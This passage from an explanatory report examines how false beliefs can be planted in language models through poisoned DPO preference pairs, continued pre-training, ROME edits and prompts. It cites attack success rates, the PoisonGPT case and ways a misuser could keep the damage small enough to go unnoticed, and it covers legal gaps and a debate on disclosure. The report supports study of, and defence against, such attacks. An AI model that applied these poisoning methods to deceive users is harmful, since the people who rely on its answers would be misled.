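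Tian and Rizoiu also used a falsehood that circulated during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, when Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires. After training on 100 passages from the misleading posts, a model included the claim of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers to general prompts about the fires. The claim appeared most often in public briefings, in seven of nine. It appeared in 3 of 36 answers after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The models often repeated the claim of arrests without the number, so searching their answers for "183" would miss many of the false claims.

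All this work used continued pre-training. The closest evidence for DPO is still Jian and Yang's work with altered images. In a further test, which they call a persuasion task, they poisoned 2% of the data, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time on the two-billion-parameter model and 87% of the time on an eight-billion-parameter model.

### Developers and governments

A developer can change anything about its own model, including the pre-training data, the preference pairs and the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation). A government that runs a developer, or can give it orders, has the same power. DPO would be a convenient way to instil false beliefs because many developers already use it, and a few hundred extra pairs about a political event might not be noticed even inside the company.

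Such training can have effects beyond the questions it covers. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' opinions shifted less on questions further from the training subjects, but the training still affected their behaviour on a gender-bias task. A government might care more about opinions like these than about facts such as birthplaces.

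Everyone who uses the model could be misled, and outsiders are the least able to find out because they can't examine the weights and have no unaltered copy for comparison. They can compare its answers with those of models from other companies or countries, though an unusual answer could be an unintended error. Staff who have seen the training data may be the best safeguard, but an employee with access to the weights could also alter a model without the company's knowledge, as Youssef and colleagues point out.

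### Documented cases

There is little public evidence of deliberate misuse, and apparently no confirmed case of anyone using DPO or a direct edit to plant a false belief in a deployed model and deceive its users.

PoisonGPT's Hugging Face page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but it did not reveal the false fact. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), people downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. Huynh told Vice that most of these people probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it.

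Cases of models acquiring false beliefs by accident are better documented. Anthropic found that an early version of one of its models sometimes mentioned "Jones Foods", an invented chicken company that was supposedly involved in its training. The company came from fictional scenarios that Anthropic had written for an experiment on misaligned models, and nobody had meant to convince a production model that it was real.

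A 2020 incident is sometimes mentioned alongside these cases but had a different cause. Amazon's assistant Alexa gave antisemitic answers drawn from misleading websites. As Tian and Rizoiu note, the fault lay in the choice of sources, so Alexa was repeating false claims that no model had learnt.

### What DPO adds for a misuser

Most demonstrations planted their falsehoods by other means.

| Demonstration | How the falsehood got in | Role of DPO |
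|---|---|---|
| Huynh and Hardouin | ROME | None |
| Chen, Huang and colleagues | ROME, SFT on one layer or a prompt | None |
| Han and colleagues | Rank-one edit | None |
| Mao and colleagues | Direct edits or prompts | None |
| Tian and Rizoiu | Continued pre-training | None |
| Jian and Yang | Poisoned preference pairs | Planted the falsehood |

*Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (2024) used DPO to make some models more persuasive, then used ROME to plant false facts in them. When these models talked with unaltered ones, the false facts spread further the longer the discussion lasted. The unaltered models were more likely to accept a false claim when it came with detailed, invented evidence.

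A system prompt takes the least compute of the alternatives because it needs no training, and in the tests by Chen, Huang and colleagues it often worked best. However, it is no use to somebody who can't control the prompt, and models often stopped asserting the claims that Slocum and colleagues put in prompts when challenged. ROME also takes much less compute than DPO. Youssef and colleagues quote timings in which a close relative of ROME took nearly three minutes to edit ten facts in a seven-billion-parameter model.

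Unlike SFT, DPO pushes directly against the true answer, and with KDPO it does less damage than SFT over hundreds of edits. These advantages would hardly matter to somebody who wants to plant one claim about King in a downloaded model, and SDF would probably give the model a deeper belief. DPO makes most sense for a misuser who can supply only preference data.

DPO's side effects would expose a careless misuser, but they are more of a deterrent to someone who wants to rewrite a person's life than to someone who wants to change one date. Ye and colleagues trained models on entirely false biographies, and a model as badly damaged as theirs would get so much else wrong about King's books and films that users would soon stop trusting it. Writing false biographies that agree with each other also takes extra work and computation. A misuser who changed one fact, and mixed the false pairs with plenty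 of ordinary ones, could avoid most of the damage, as the stable general scores of Jian and Yang's poisoned models suggest.

### Law and platform rules

Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to change their behaviour, including by poisoning training data. This protects a hospital's system from an outside attacker, but it does little to stop a developer from planting a false belief in its own model, because the developer is authorised to change it.

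Youssef and colleagues reviewed the rules in early 2025 and found that most others, including California's AI Transparency Act and China's measures on generative AI, either dealt with the original training and its data or did not deal with risk at all. They see this as a gap because ROME alters a finished model without a training set. Such rules can more easily cover DPO with false pairs, at least when it takes place during the original training, because the pairs are training data that an inspector could ask to see.

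Hugging Face removed PoisonGPT, and a spokesperson told Vice that "intentionally deceptive content goes against our content policy". The removal came after Mithril Security had announced the edit, so the case does not show that Hugging Face would have found it independently.

Youssef and colleagues would like hosting sites to verify that a published model results from the training its publisher describes. They also suggest a voluntary badge for publishers who declare their edits, with more prominent placement as a reward. A badge could help honest publishers explain corrections, such as updating the World Cup winner. People who plant falsehoods to deceive would not apply for one, or would declare a harmless edit and leave out the deceptive one.

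### Telling users and the model

Anthropic's researchers were wary of using planted beliefs outside research, for two reasons. Models often express discomfort at the idea of being taught falsehoods, and nobody knows whether their preferences deserve moral weight. Models that come to expect training on falsehoods may also stop believing true things that people tell them. If a developer does use SDF on a widely deployed model, Wang, Griffin and colleagues recommend announcing it publicly and telling the model that it has had such training, without necessarily listing the false facts.

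Keeping the list of planted errors secret creates a problem for users. If a developer disclosed only that some answers are false, users would doubt all of them, but with a complete list, attackers would know exactly which answers to ignore. The developer could instead disclose only the subject, for example by stating that answers on how to produce certain toxins are deliberately unreliable. A toxicologist would then know to look elsewhere. So would an attacker, but a careful attacker would check the answers anyway, and over time people could compile their own list of the errors.

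The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected to the whole approach soon after its publication. Kulveit argued that misleading models on purpose is brittle, sets up an adversarial relationship, and makes models more paranoid and distressed. Kulveit compared the models to Soviet party members, who could repeat what they read in *Pravda* without truly believing it.

Sam Marks, who had proposed the project at Anthropic, accepted that the first two objections apply to deployed models but thought that disclosure would remove most of the harm. If a virology lecturer announced on the first day that the course contained some false material to hinder anyone who wanted to build a weapon, Marks thought, most students would not feel betrayed and would still trust the lecturer about other things. On brittleness, Marks replied that the training uses documents and doesn't teach the assistant to recite the claims.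 When the researchers told a model about the training and asked for the truth, it still gave the planted answers. Marks still considered brittleness an open empirical question.

Kulveit doubted that research models and deployed models can be kept apart. Experimenters try to make their tests resemble real use, so a model often can't tell which it is in, and distrust learnt in one could carry over to the other. Marks answered that deployed models run in far larger numbers, which matters if deceiving them wrongs them. Marks added that it is also more important for deployed models to be able to believe their developers, for instance if a developer one day wants to offer a misaligned model a deal in return for admitting its aims. But Marks was somewhat unsure of this, because a deployed model might suspect it is being tested.

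They also disagreed about what disclosure would achieve. Pre-training data is full of lies and spam that nobody can entirely remove, but the developer controls fine-tuning. The objection, in a passage that Kulveit said AI models had mostly written, was that admitting to lies in fine-tuning would signal that even the most trusted source is corrupt. Marks asked whether a narrower statement would have the same effect, one saying that the developer had added false virology textbooks and no other misleading material. Experimenters could test this by giving a model such a statement and measuring how much it then trusts its developer on other subjects.

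Kulveit's objection is stronger for DPO than for SDF in one respect. SDF imitates ordinary documents, which contain both truth and error, so a model need not treat them as reliable. In DPO, the developer uses its own signal of quality, the preference label, to favour a known falsehood over the truth. Disclosure might also be a bigger problem with DPO, because the planted belief may be shallow enough for a warning to undo it, though nobody seems to have tested this.
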